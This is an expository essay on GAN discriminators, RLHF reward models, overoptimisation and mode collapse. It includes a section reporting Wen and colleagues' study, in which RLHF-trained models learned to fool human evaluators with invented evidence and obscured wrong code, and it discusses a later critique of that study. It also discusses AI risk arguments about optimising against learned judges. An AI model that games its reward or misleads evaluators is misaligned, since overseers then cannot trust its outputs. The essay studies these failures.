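Running the verifier repeatedly helps with errors that it sometimes catches. If one run has a 5% chance of detecting a certain flaw, and the runs are independent, the chance that all of 64 runs miss it is $0.95^{64}$, or about 4%. The resulting labels are much better than those from a single run, and the verifier can learn something new from them. But if the verifier never detects an error, more runs don't help, and the procedure would label the proof as correct and train the next verifier on that label.

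The finished model's results suggest that such errors were not common enough to spoil the training. Mathematicians graded its best proofs and judged that it had completely solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, they gave it 118 out of 120. The Putnam proofs they accepted as complete had also passed all 64 of the verifier's checks.

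## What the retrained judge measures: resemblance to data or human approval

Mathematicians could check DeepSeek's proofs, but nobody can check an essay or a piece of advice that way, so a high score from the judge is often the only evidence that it is good. The argument for co-adaptation assumes that continued retraining keeps the score reliable. How reliable it is depends on whether the judge's labels record where a sample came from, as in a discriminator, or what people thought of it, as in a reward model.

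### Labels of origin and labels of quality

A GAN's training program labels each image as real or generated according to its source, so the labels require no human work and contain no mistakes. The discriminator can also use them to learn faults that people overlook. For example, it can learn to penalise mismatched earrings without being given a rule that earrings come in pairs.

Human verdicts take time and are often wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked students with Python experience whether programs written by a language model were correct. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases, but they still misjudged 31% of the programs from a model that had not yet been trained with RLHF. At that rate, one student would need almost 11 hours to judge a single batch of 64 programs.

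A label of origin correctly records where an answer came from, but it doesn't measure how good the answer is. In the distillation experiments by Ye and colleagues, the teacher's answer counted as the better one in every pair. If the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, made an arithmetic mistake and the student didn't, the discriminator was still trained to prefer the answer with the mistake. Human verdicts are at least judgments of quality, though they are sometimes wrong.

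### Where the pressure to score higher stops

A discriminator compares the generator's output with a fixed target, the data distribution. Once the generator matches that distribution, every image scores ½, so no change to a sample would raise its score.

A reward model's scores don't level out in this way. Suppose that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and write $u(x,y)$ for how much they value answer $y$ to prompt $x$. With unlimited comparisons, the best reward model is:

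$$r^*(x,y) = u(x,y) + c(x)$$

The constant $c(x)$ is arbitrary, as it is for a Bradley–Terry discriminator. But the discriminator's best score, $\log(\tau/q)$, depends on the student's distribution $q$, while the reward model's best score doesn't depend on the policy's distribution. When a student starts to give an answer more often, $q$ rises and the discriminator's score for that answer falls, whereas a perfectly refreshed reward model's score for an answer stays the same when the policy gives it more often.

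Refreshing a reward model therefore makes it more accurate about the policy's current answers, but doesn't reduce the policy's incentive to raise its score further. That incentive is harmless while the scores are right. But once the policy has made all the real improvements it can find, it can raise its score only by exploiting the reward model's errors.

A KL penalty does create a stopping point. Rearranging the formula that Korbak and colleagues derived for the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ gives:

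$$r(x) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} = \beta \log Z$$

The right-hand side is the same for every output, so at the optimum all outputs earn the same reward after the penalty, much as all images score ½ at a GAN's solution. But the data determine where a GAN's training stops, while in RLHF this depends on the developer's choice of $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model, whether or not the resulting answers are good.

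### The limit set by imitation

A GAN's stopping point limits its quality, because a generator that matches the data is on average only as good as the data. Suppose a teacher answers a question correctly 90% of the time, and a student has reached 95%. The best discriminator gives the student's correct answers a score of $\log(0.90/0.95)$, or about −0.05, and its wrong answers $\log(0.10/0.05)$, or about 0.69. It rewards the wrong answers because the student gives them less often than the teacher does.

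The main reason to accept the risks of a reward model is that a policy trained with one can outperform the human examples. The RLHF policy of Stiennon and colleagues beat the human-written summaries, while a much larger model trained only to imitate those summaries did not.

An apparent exception is that Ye and colleagues' largest student, trained with a discriminator, scored slightly higher on the main test than the teacher it was imitating. GPT-4o assigned those scores, while the discriminator measured resemblance to the teacher. A student that hasn't fully matched its teacher can differ from it in ways that another judge happens to prefer, but the discriminator's objective doesn't push the student towards those differences.

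Developers can raise the limit by imitating better data, as Mao and colleagues did with reference images from another generator. They can also draw several outputs and keep the one the judge scores highest. If quality is normally distributed and the judge is perfect, the best of 16 outputs is on average about 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical one. This exceeds the quality of the data, but it maximises the judge's score, so the judge's errors matter again.

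### The dispute over generated faces

A 2022 argument about faces centred on the difference between imitating data and maximising a score. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) responded to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had argued in 2009 that human value is fragile. Yudkowsky thought that leaving one component out of a description of what people want could ruin the result. If the description omitted boredom, for example, the preferred future might be one perfect moment repeated again and again.

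Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose stops looking like a face, yet models trained on many photographs don't leave out the nose. As evidence, she showed eight GAN-generated faces from a website, without picking the best. Someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. She thought a model trained on plenty of examples would make much smaller errors.

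Her argument has three steps:

1. Models trained on enough faces leave out nothing important about faces.
2. Models can learn human values from examples about as well as they learn faces.
3. An AI that acts on such a model of human values will bring about a world that people consider good.

Few critics disputed what she wrote about faces. She had once seen a face made of neon green goo, and Ege Erdil, who debated the essay with Ronny Fernandez in a published conversation, expected one or two very unrealistic faces in a million. Erdil objected that an error rate like this is acceptable only when errors do little harm. The developers of a face generator can look at a bad face and correct the model, but developers wouldn't get that chance if the first serious error were a catastrophe.

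Other critics objected that a capable AI would certainly understand human values and that the hard part was getting it to pursue them. Grace's defenders answered that training needs a target. If a network can learn a good model of human values early, while people can still change an AI's goals, developers could use that model as the target.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that an AI could learn a standard and still go wrong when acting on it. He wanted to see the image that a learned standard would rate as most face-like, and doubted that it would look human. A judge can recognise every ordinary face and still give its highest score to something monstrous. An AI that tried to make the world as good as possible by a learned standard would likewise be searching for the world that scores highest.

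Several people replied that face generators don't search for a maximum. They turn random noise into samples, most of which resemble ordinary photographs. One commenter posted the face that a GAN called StyleGAN2-ADA produces when all its noise inputs are zero, their most probable value, and it looked normal. But that picture comes from the centre of the generator's noise distribution, whereas Soares was asking about the image that a judge would score highest.

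Soares's side answered that sampling is the wrong model for the tasks people care about. Someone who wants an excellent essay, rather than a typical one, needs a judge that stays accurate while a search optimizes hard for high scores. Such a judge is much harder to build than one that is accurate on typical essays.

One of Grace's defenders thought that a planner could also work by sampling plausible plans and favouring those that a judge scores highly, much as image generators combine a model of what pictures look like with a text prompt. The commenter acknowledged that giving the judge more weight produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

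A simple calculation shows when sampling is enough. Let $g$ be the share of generated plans that are really good, and $b$ the share that are bad but fool the judge. If the judge accepts these plans and no others, the share of accepted plans that are bad is $b/(g+b)$. Suppose that one plan in a million fools the judge:

| Share of generated plans that are good | Share of accepted plans that are bad |
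|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% |

Sampling protects against a flawed judge when the generator already does the task well, and fails when good outputs are rarer than convincing bad ones. Faces are about the easiest case, because almost every sample from a face generator is an acceptable face. Plans that go well beyond anything in the training data would be among the hardest.

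The defender of sampling also called it a straw man to assume that the judge stays fixed while the planner improves, since developers could keep retraining both. An opponent answered this argument for co-adaptation by considering its best possible version, in which many human labellers replace the learned judge. The opponent argued that training would still favour plans that look good to the labellers, and that on a hard enough task it may be easier to fool them than to succeed.

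Erdil and Fernandez, who disagreed about much of the essay, both accepted this difference between faces and values. People can judge a picture of a face almost perfectly because the picture only has to look like a face. A plan that looks good can still turn out badly. In Fernandez's example of keeping a diamond in a room, many outcomes look like success to a person even though the diamond may be gone.

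### What happens if the discriminator stops training

One commenter in the same discussion expected that if a face GAN's discriminator stopped training while its generator continued, the generator would start to produce strange, inhuman images. The commenter had not tried this. They saw the same danger in reinforcement learning, where the policy can exploit the judge once new labels stop arriving.

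Experiments with other frozen judges support much of this. Soares would have expected Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images, but Santurkar and colleagues' robust classifier shows that maximizing a frozen judge's score need not produce something monstrous. In text, Ye and colleagues' frozen discriminator led to absurdly long answers.

None of these judges had trained against an opponent that kept changing, as a GAN's discriminator does, before it was frozen. The reward models that Ibarz and colleagues froze come closer to the case in the prediction, because each had kept learning while an agent trained on its scores, and new agents still exploited some of them severely. None of these experiments froze a face generator's discriminator, so they leave the prediction about faces plausible but untested.

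In theory, the outcome depends on when the discriminator stops training. At a GAN's ideal solution, the discriminator scores every image ½, so training the generator against it would change nothing. A real discriminator still has small errors, and training the generator further would push it towards the most overrated images. Metz and colleagues' argument implies that the generator would eventually produce only the top-scoring image, losing its variety even if that image looked normal.

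The faces on the website avoid this problem because the generator's training has ended. Producing a face means running the generator on new noise, with no search for a higher score.

### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

Erdil had also warned that a GAN-like scheme for teaching human values would train an AI to look good to people instead of being good. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF has this effect, using real human evaluators and tasks with known correct answers.

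In the first of two tasks, a language model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the second, it wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. The models had about 7 billion parameters and had first been trained to imitate good examples.

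Wen and colleagues then trained the models with three rewards. For question answering, they used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of arguments about such questions and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as well as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.63).

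To measure the effect, they hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. None of the participants knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and all earned more for correct verdicts.

The models became hardly any more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often:

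| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the difference comes from how it presented its wrong answers. With the task-specific reward model, readers did worse than chance.

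Readers used their full three minutes with both models. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Carelessness therefore doesn't explain the change. Depending on the reward, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes judging the model's output after RLHF, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people either.

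The models had learned to remove the signs that people use to spot errors. Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one option and then chose the other, or invented evidence that had nothing to do with the question. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented, including statistics, was more convincing. Incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, a program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

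The programming result is less surprising than the other two because training rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and the evaluators then checked the programs with simple tests. The model didn't need to learn anything else about people.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and people's approval of wrong answers rose much less than under the other rewards. This suggests that the models became misleading because of the flawed rewards, not because of reinforcement learning alone. In the question-answering task, however, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing because the reward didn't depend on them.

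### Doubts about the experiment

A later review of the code casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims.

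Chandna and colleagues describe their own limited evidence as "partial", but they still consider the bugs serious enough to threaten the conclusions. They also distinguish between user feedback and feedback from hired annotators, and doubt that the experiment reveals much about standard RLHF, which relies on annotators.

In the original paper, Wen and colleagues' summary of their training data lists the question and answer options as the model's input in the question-answering task, but not the passage. A model that couldn't see the passage would have had little chance of becoming more accurate, and could have raised its reward mainly by arguing better. The summary may be incomplete, since some of the model's arguments quote the passage.

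The successful training run with true correctness as the reward only partly resolves these doubts. It suggests that the reinforcement learning code worked, but for question answering the run did not use the learned reward models, so it could not have revealed faults in them.

The criticism is mainly about how the models came to write misleading answers. Human evaluators approved far more of the wrong answers written after RLHF than of those written before it, so the experiment still shows that optimisation can produce answers that fool motivated people under time pressure. But it is weak evidence that a well-built RLHF pipeline would do the same.

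### Retraining on mistaken labels

Wen and colleagues never retrained their reward models, but the verdicts they collected on the trained models' answers are the kind of labels that retraining would use. Those verdicts therefore show what a retrained judge would learn.

In the first row of the table, people approved 41.0% of the wrong answers written before RLHF and 65.1% of those written after it. The best raw score for a judge fitted to these yes-or-no verdicts is the log-odds of approval, which is −0.36 for the old style of wrong answer and 0.62 for the new one. The retrained judge therefore scores the new, misleading style about one point higher, which rewards the policy for using it more.

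A discriminator would give wrong but convincing answers lower scores if the policy produced them more often than they appear in the reference data, even if nobody noticed the errors. A retrained reward model can't do this, because its labels come from the people who were fooled.

More labels help only if the mistakes are random. Suppose people prefer the better of two answers 90% of the time, but one verdict in five is random. The better answer still wins 82% of comparisons, so the reward model learns the right order, with a smaller gap between the two scores. If instead 70% of people are misled into preferring the worse answer, the reward model learns the wrong order. A hundred comparisons would estimate that 70% to within about 9 percentage points and ten thousand to within about 1, so more labels would only measure the mistaken preference more precisely.

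The effect of several rounds depends on which model the KL penalty is measured from. Suppose that 1% of a model's wrong answers are in the misleading style at the start, that the judge scores this style one point higher in every round, and that the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.5. At the optimum of the first round, the share is about 7%. If developers restart from the original model each time and measure the penalty from there, the share stays at 7%. If they carry the policy over and measure the penalty from its latest version, each round multiplies the odds of the misleading style by the same factor, and the share reaches about 35% after two rounds and 80% after three.

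Retraining on mistaken labels can also hide the problem. Before retraining, reward models have to extrapolate to score a new kind of answer, so two models may well give it different scores. Bukharin and colleagues used such disagreement to find exploits. Once both models have trained on the same mistaken labels, they both give the wrong score, and there is no longer a disagreement that might prompt someone to look more closely.

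## Mode collapse and the loss of variety

In mode collapse, a generator produces only a few of the kinds of output in its training data. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, which usually means a common kind of output, such as the digit 3 or a face in profile. Training can fail this way even when every output is labeled correctly. If a face generator produces the same convincing face a thousand times, a person who checks the images one by one finds nothing to correct.

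Variety was one of the attractions of GANs. Goodfellow gives the example of predicting the next frame in a video of a moving head. A network that minimises its average squared error blends all the plausible positions, so the ears almost vanish. A GAN can produce a sharp image of one position, but that image doesn't show whether the generator would ever produce any of the others.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues warned against training the generator too long between discriminator updates, and called the resulting loss of variety "the Helvetica scenario". Between updates the discriminator is a fixed judge, so the generator's best response is to produce only the output that the discriminator scores highest.

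### Two kinds of image

Suppose that real images divide evenly between two kinds, A and B, while the generator produces 90% A and 10% B, all of them flawless. The best discriminator gives them these scores:

$$D^*(A) = \frac{0.5}{0.5+0.9} \approx 0.36 \qquad D^*(B) = \frac{0.5}{0.5+0.1} \approx 0.83$$

B images now score more than twice as high as equally good A images, so the generator shifts towards B. The result depends on how far it shifts before the discriminator retrains.

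A simple model shows the effect. The density ratio of real to generated images is 9 times as high for B as for A, which equals the generator's current odds of producing A. Let each round divide those odds by the same factor raised to a power $\eta$. A larger $\eta$ represents more generator training between discriminator updates. Starting from 90% A, the generator's share of A images changes as follows:

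| $\eta$ | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 63% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 99.98% |

With little training between updates, the generator settles towards the even split. At $\eta = 2$, it swaps the two shares forever. Above $\eta = 2$, each swing is wider than the last, and soon almost all the images in a round are of one kind. In every row, the discriminator is perfect for the generator it last trained against.

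Metz and colleagues saw much the same in a real network, a small GAN trained on points from eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator moved around the circle from cluster to cluster and never put much probability on more than one at a time.

### Anticipating the discriminator's response

Their remedy, the unrolled GAN, works out how the discriminator would respond before it updates the generator. One generator update has three steps:

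1. Starting from the current discriminator, calculate the next $K$ updates it would make against the current generator.
2. Score the generator's samples with the resulting discriminator.
3. Adjust the generator to improve that score, taking into account that a different generator would have led to different discriminator updates.

The real discriminator then makes one ordinary update. Write $f$ for the GAN's value function, $\theta_G$ for the generator's parameters and $\theta_D^K$ for the discriminator's parameters after $K$ calculated updates. The generator follows this gradient:

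$$\frac{df_K}{d\theta_G} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_G} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_D^K}\,\frac{d\theta_D^K}{d\theta_G}$$

An ordinary GAN uses only the first term. The second term measures how the discriminator's response to a change in the generator would affect the generator's loss. If the generator moves towards producing a single image, the discriminator's updates lower that image's score, so the second term reduces the benefit of the move.

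Updating the real discriminator $K$ times before each generator step would not have the same effect, because the generator would still treat the result as fixed. The second term also disappears as $K$ becomes very large, because at the discriminator's optimum a small change in its parameters no longer changes $f$.

With ten calculated updates, the generator quickly spread over all eight clusters. Metz and colleagues then tried a harder dataset, in which each image combines three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. The table gives the average number of combinations that the generator produced:

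| Discriminator's size relative to the generator | No unrolling | 1 update | 5 updates | 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Unrolling helped with both discriminators, although results varied a lot between runs and a single unrolled update made no clear difference for the larger one. Doubling the discriminator's size helped more than unrolling ten updates. Unrolling also takes a lot of computation, since every generator step must compute $K$ discriminator updates and differentiate through them.

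Another approach, minibatch discrimination, gives the discriminator a whole batch at once. Metz and colleagues list it among the tricks that GAN training often needed. In the example with two kinds of image, a single A image is only 1.8 times as likely to come from the generator as from the data, but a batch of eight A images is about 110 times as likely, so the lack of variety is much easier to detect.

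### The limits of a finite discriminator

The effect of discriminator size has a theoretical counterpart. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, consider a generator that has stored $m$ random real images and only ever repeats those. They prove that no discriminator with $p$ parameters can gain more than $\epsilon$ over random guessing, as measured by the GAN objective, once $m$ reaches roughly

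$$m \approx \frac{c\,p\,\log(p/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and the formula omits some terms for how steeply the networks and the objective can change. The argument resembles the reasoning behind opinion polls:

1. For any one discriminator, the average score over $m$ random images is close to the average over the whole distribution. The chance of an error larger than $\epsilon$ falls exponentially as $m\epsilon^2$ grows.
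2. Discriminators with almost the same parameters give almost the same scores, so a finite list can represent all of them. The length of this list grows exponentially with $p$.
3. When $m$ is large enough, the chance of error is so small that the averages are probably close for every discriminator on the list.

The number of images a generator needs to fool the discriminator therefore depends on the discriminator's size, however varied the data are. Showing the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because its capacity is the limit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Goodfellow and colleagues used in their proof, does reflect the missing variety. Arora and colleagues show that, for a bell curve in many dimensions, the divergence between the full distribution and a finite sample from it is at its maximum.

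The bound still allows a lot of variety. For a discriminator with a million parameters and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it is 100 million images even without the constant and the logarithm. The theorem shows only that a collapsed solution can exist, and training might never find it. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) argues that discriminators designed for a particular family of generators can in principle reduce mode collapse. The bound of Arora and colleagues allows any generator, even a list of stored images, and a restricted generator may be unable to exploit the same weakness.

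### Estimating variety with the birthday paradox

Measuring a real generator's variety is difficult because nobody can look through hundreds of thousands of images for repeats. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is just over 50%, although there are 365 days to choose from. In general, if a generator produces $N$ different images equally often, the chance of a duplicate among $s$ samples is about

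$$1 - e^{-s^2/2N}$$

Duplicates therefore become likely when $s$ is near the square root of $N$. Arora and Zhang generated a batch of images, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked them by eye for near-duplicates.

Arora and Zhang first tested GANs trained on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. With DCGAN, a standard design for images, a batch of 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. They squared the batch size for a rough upper estimate of 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the number of training photographs. The formula gives about 115,000 for that batch size, and about 89,000 when applied to their finding that a batch of 640 contained a duplicate 90% of the time. A different design, ALI, needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates as often as DCGAN did with 400, which suggests up to a million distinct faces.

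On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they tested the best GAN then available. They needed batches of 500 to find duplicates among aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships, but batches of only 50 for cars and frogs. That implies the generator could produce at most about 2,500 different cars, while the dataset has 6,000. The most similar training photographs looked quite different from the duplicates, so the generator had lost variety without simply memorising its data.

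Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight different sizes. Variety grew almost in proportion to discriminator size before levelling off. The result fits the theory, though they call the experiment a crude first test.

The birthday test can underestimate the range of a generator that produces some images much more often than others. A generator that produced one image 10% of the time would often repeat it within 20 samples, even if its other images never repeated. The test also works poorly on blurry images, and results for a collection of bedroom photographs were inconclusive. The estimates apply to GANs from 2017 and earlier, so they don't show how much variety later generators have.

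Someone looking at a page of samples would hardly notice that the generator was limited to 160,000 faces. Metz and colleagues point out that missing modes can make samples look better, because the generator can devote its capacity to the most common kinds of image. Judging images one at a time can therefore favour a generator that has lost variety.

### Why a refreshed reward model does not restore variety

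Suppose A and B are equally good ways to answer a question, and a policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. A discriminator trained to distinguish the policy's answers from reference answers split evenly between A and B would score B higher by $\log 9$, about 2.2 points. An accurate reward model would still give both the same score after retraining, because its scores don't depend on how often the policy gives each answer.

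The KL penalty is therefore often the main protection for variety in RLHF. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the policy it leads to. For a single prompt, training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to one. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint, setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

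$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the optimum that Korbak and colleagues described, $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this formula to compare any two outputs:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

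If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the odds stay as they were in the starting model. A policy that starts at 90% A and 10% B keeps that ratio at every value of $\beta$. But a small difference in reward can change the odds enormously. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes an output about $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that started out equally likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same advantage makes it only 2.7 times as likely.

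When the rarer output has the higher reward, exactly one value of $\beta$ makes the two equally likely. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the rewards are 0.75 and 1.0, the higher-scoring output starts out about 6.7 times less likely, and the two become equally likely at $\beta \approx 0.13$. The lower-scoring output is more common above that value and less common below it. A single $\beta$ will rarely make dozens of good answers equally likely.

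Juneja and colleagues prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every output the starting model can produce keeps a probability above zero. This seems to contradict the previous result, but both follow from the same formula. Their guarantee does little to preserve useful variety, because an output that is $10^{43}$ times rarer than another will never appear in practice.

Sampling makes recovery even harder. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), which studies image generators, notes that the penalty acts only on images the current model produces. Once a kind of image stops appearing in the samples, training has no examples from which to restore it.

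Repeated rounds can narrow the policy further if developers measure the penalty from the latest policy each time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, if the rewards stay the same, $k$ such rounds have the same optimum as a single round with $\beta/k$. But in experiments, resetting the reference policy led to much higher true reward than lowering $\beta$ did, so the formula doesn't capture all the effects of resetting.

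Developers can instead make the reward depend on how often the policy produces each output. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each output's reward by its probability under the current policy. If A and B both have a reward of 1, and the policy produces A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, it receives about 1.1 for A and 10 for B. It therefore shifts towards B, much as it would with a discriminator.

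*MaD-RL* (2026) samples many answers, counts how often each occurs and rewards the policy for matching a known target distribution. The reward is closely related to a discriminator's density ratio, but it is computed by counting instead of with a discriminator. This method suits tasks with a limited set of answers. It would be harder to apply directly to essays, because almost every essay is unique and nobody knows the right distribution.

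GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward only for outputs above a quality threshold. Among these, they give rarer outputs a bonus that exactly cancels the starting model's bias toward common ones. The optimal model then produces all the good outputs equally often. The judge's score determines which outputs count as good, so the method would also promote an exploit that passes the threshold.

### Where language models lose variety

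These formulas describe an ideal end point. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety at each stage of training in Olmo 3, a family of openly released language models. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning.

They compared two versions with 7 billion parameters. Think learned from the worked solutions of two reasoning models, while Instruct started from an early version of Think and learned from a wider range of sources. Both went through fine-tuning on example answers, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, and finally reinforcement learning. The changes below are percentages of the variety in the original model, before any of these stages:

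| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

Most of the loss came before reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues found that models that skipped the first two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety. Olmo's reinforcement learning used checkable rewards and no KL penalty, so the results do not rule out that reward models reduce variety. The results are also averages, and the loss varied widely between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the original variety from Instruct.

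Some of the lost variety was worthless because it consisted of differences among wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues excluded this part by measuring variety among correct answers only. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss remained, compared with 38% on a set of programming problems.

The loss of variety in creative writing was easy to miss. Both final models' stories beat the original model's in more than 97% of comparisons by a language-model judge, but their variety in meaning fell by about 63%. Think's wording became more varied, so a measure based on vocabulary would have shown an increase in variety.

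Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that prompting alone could make models give similar answers before any fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning data could reveal and amplify this tendency but not create it. If they are right, the starting model $\pi_0$ is already narrow in some respects. A KL penalty would then help to preserve that narrowness, since equally rewarded answers keep the proportions they had in $\pi_0$.

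### Whether mode collapse is a form of overoptimisation

In an online discussion of Gao and colleagues' paper on overoptimisation, one commenter thought that mode collapse in GANs was largely unrelated to the effect the paper measured.

Mode collapse and overoptimisation can occur separately. Overoptimisation requires an error in the judge, because true quality can't fall while a perfect measure of it rises. But a policy trained only to maximise a perfect reward could still collapse to repeating one excellent text. Conversely, a policy that exploits a judge's preference for length could write varied answers that are all too long.

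But the problems share a cause, since both get worse when a model optimises strongly against a fixed judge. In the collapse that Arora and colleagues describe, the generator also exploits the discriminator. It hasn't matched the data, but it gets a nearly perfect score by repeating a limited set of images, because the discriminator is too small to detect the repetition.

Gao and colleagues' experiments can't settle the matter, because their gold reward model scored each answer separately. A policy that gave the same good answer every time would still have had a high gold score. Giving the same answer every time lowers true quality only if variety is part of what people want. The commenter's claim is reasonable for a task with one right answer, but much less so for creative work.

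### Restoring variety in live accompaniment

Variety matters in live musical accompaniment. The policy in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* relied on a few safe chords until Yusong Wu and colleagues added a discriminator. Their KL penalty alone, with $\beta = 0.001$, was too weak to prevent this.

If $D(y)$ is the discriminator's estimate that a chord sequence $y$ comes from a real song, the policy receives an extra reward:

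$$R_{\text{adv}}(y) = -\log(1 - D(y))$$

This is added with equal weight to the score for fitting the melody and to penalties for faults such as long silences.

For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator trains once every five updates. After that, it trains only when the average extra reward over the last three policy updates is above 1.0, which gives a weaker policy time to improve. A single sequence gets an extra reward of 1.0 when the discriminator gives it a 63% chance of being real. In one run of 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator trained only 67 times, including 40 times during the first 200 policy updates.

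Wu and colleagues measured harmony as the share of the time that the melody note belonged to the chord. For variety they used the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of different patterns in a set of sequences:

| System | Harmony | Variety | Harmony on an unseen dataset | Variety on an unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
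| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

On the main test, adding the discriminator closed about four-fifths of the gap in variety between the policy trained without it and real songs, and harmony improved slightly. The policy trained only by imitation had more variety than real songs but the worst harmony, so more variety is not always better. The gain from the discriminator held across three random seeds. It was larger with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, where variety rose from 16.9 to 26.6.

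Increasing the discriminator's influence or the information it received did not help. Doubling the weight of its reward lowered harmony to 0.456 and left variety almost unchanged at 26.3. Giving it the melody as well as the chords reduced variety to 23.5, perhaps because it could then memorise melody-chord pairs from the training data.

This discriminator had an easier task than one looking for repeated faces. A sequence that alternates between two chords repeats within a single output, so the discriminator can detect the repetition without comparing outputs. When a chatbot tells every user the same good joke, no single conversation shows the repetition. A discriminator could still learn that the joke is far more common in the chatbot's answers than in the reference data, but only if that data had the right variety of jokes.

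Wu and colleagues also asked 12 experienced musicians to play with three systems: the policy with the discriminator, the one that only imitated, and ReaLchords, an earlier system trained by reinforcement learning. The musicians did not know which was which. They played a fixed melody, improvised with a change of key, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. They then rated how well and how quickly each system adapted and how much control they felt.

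The policy with the discriminator had the highest average on all three questions. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and sense of control. In the live sessions, its variety score was 11.8, compared with 9.8 for ReaLchords, and harmony was almost the same.

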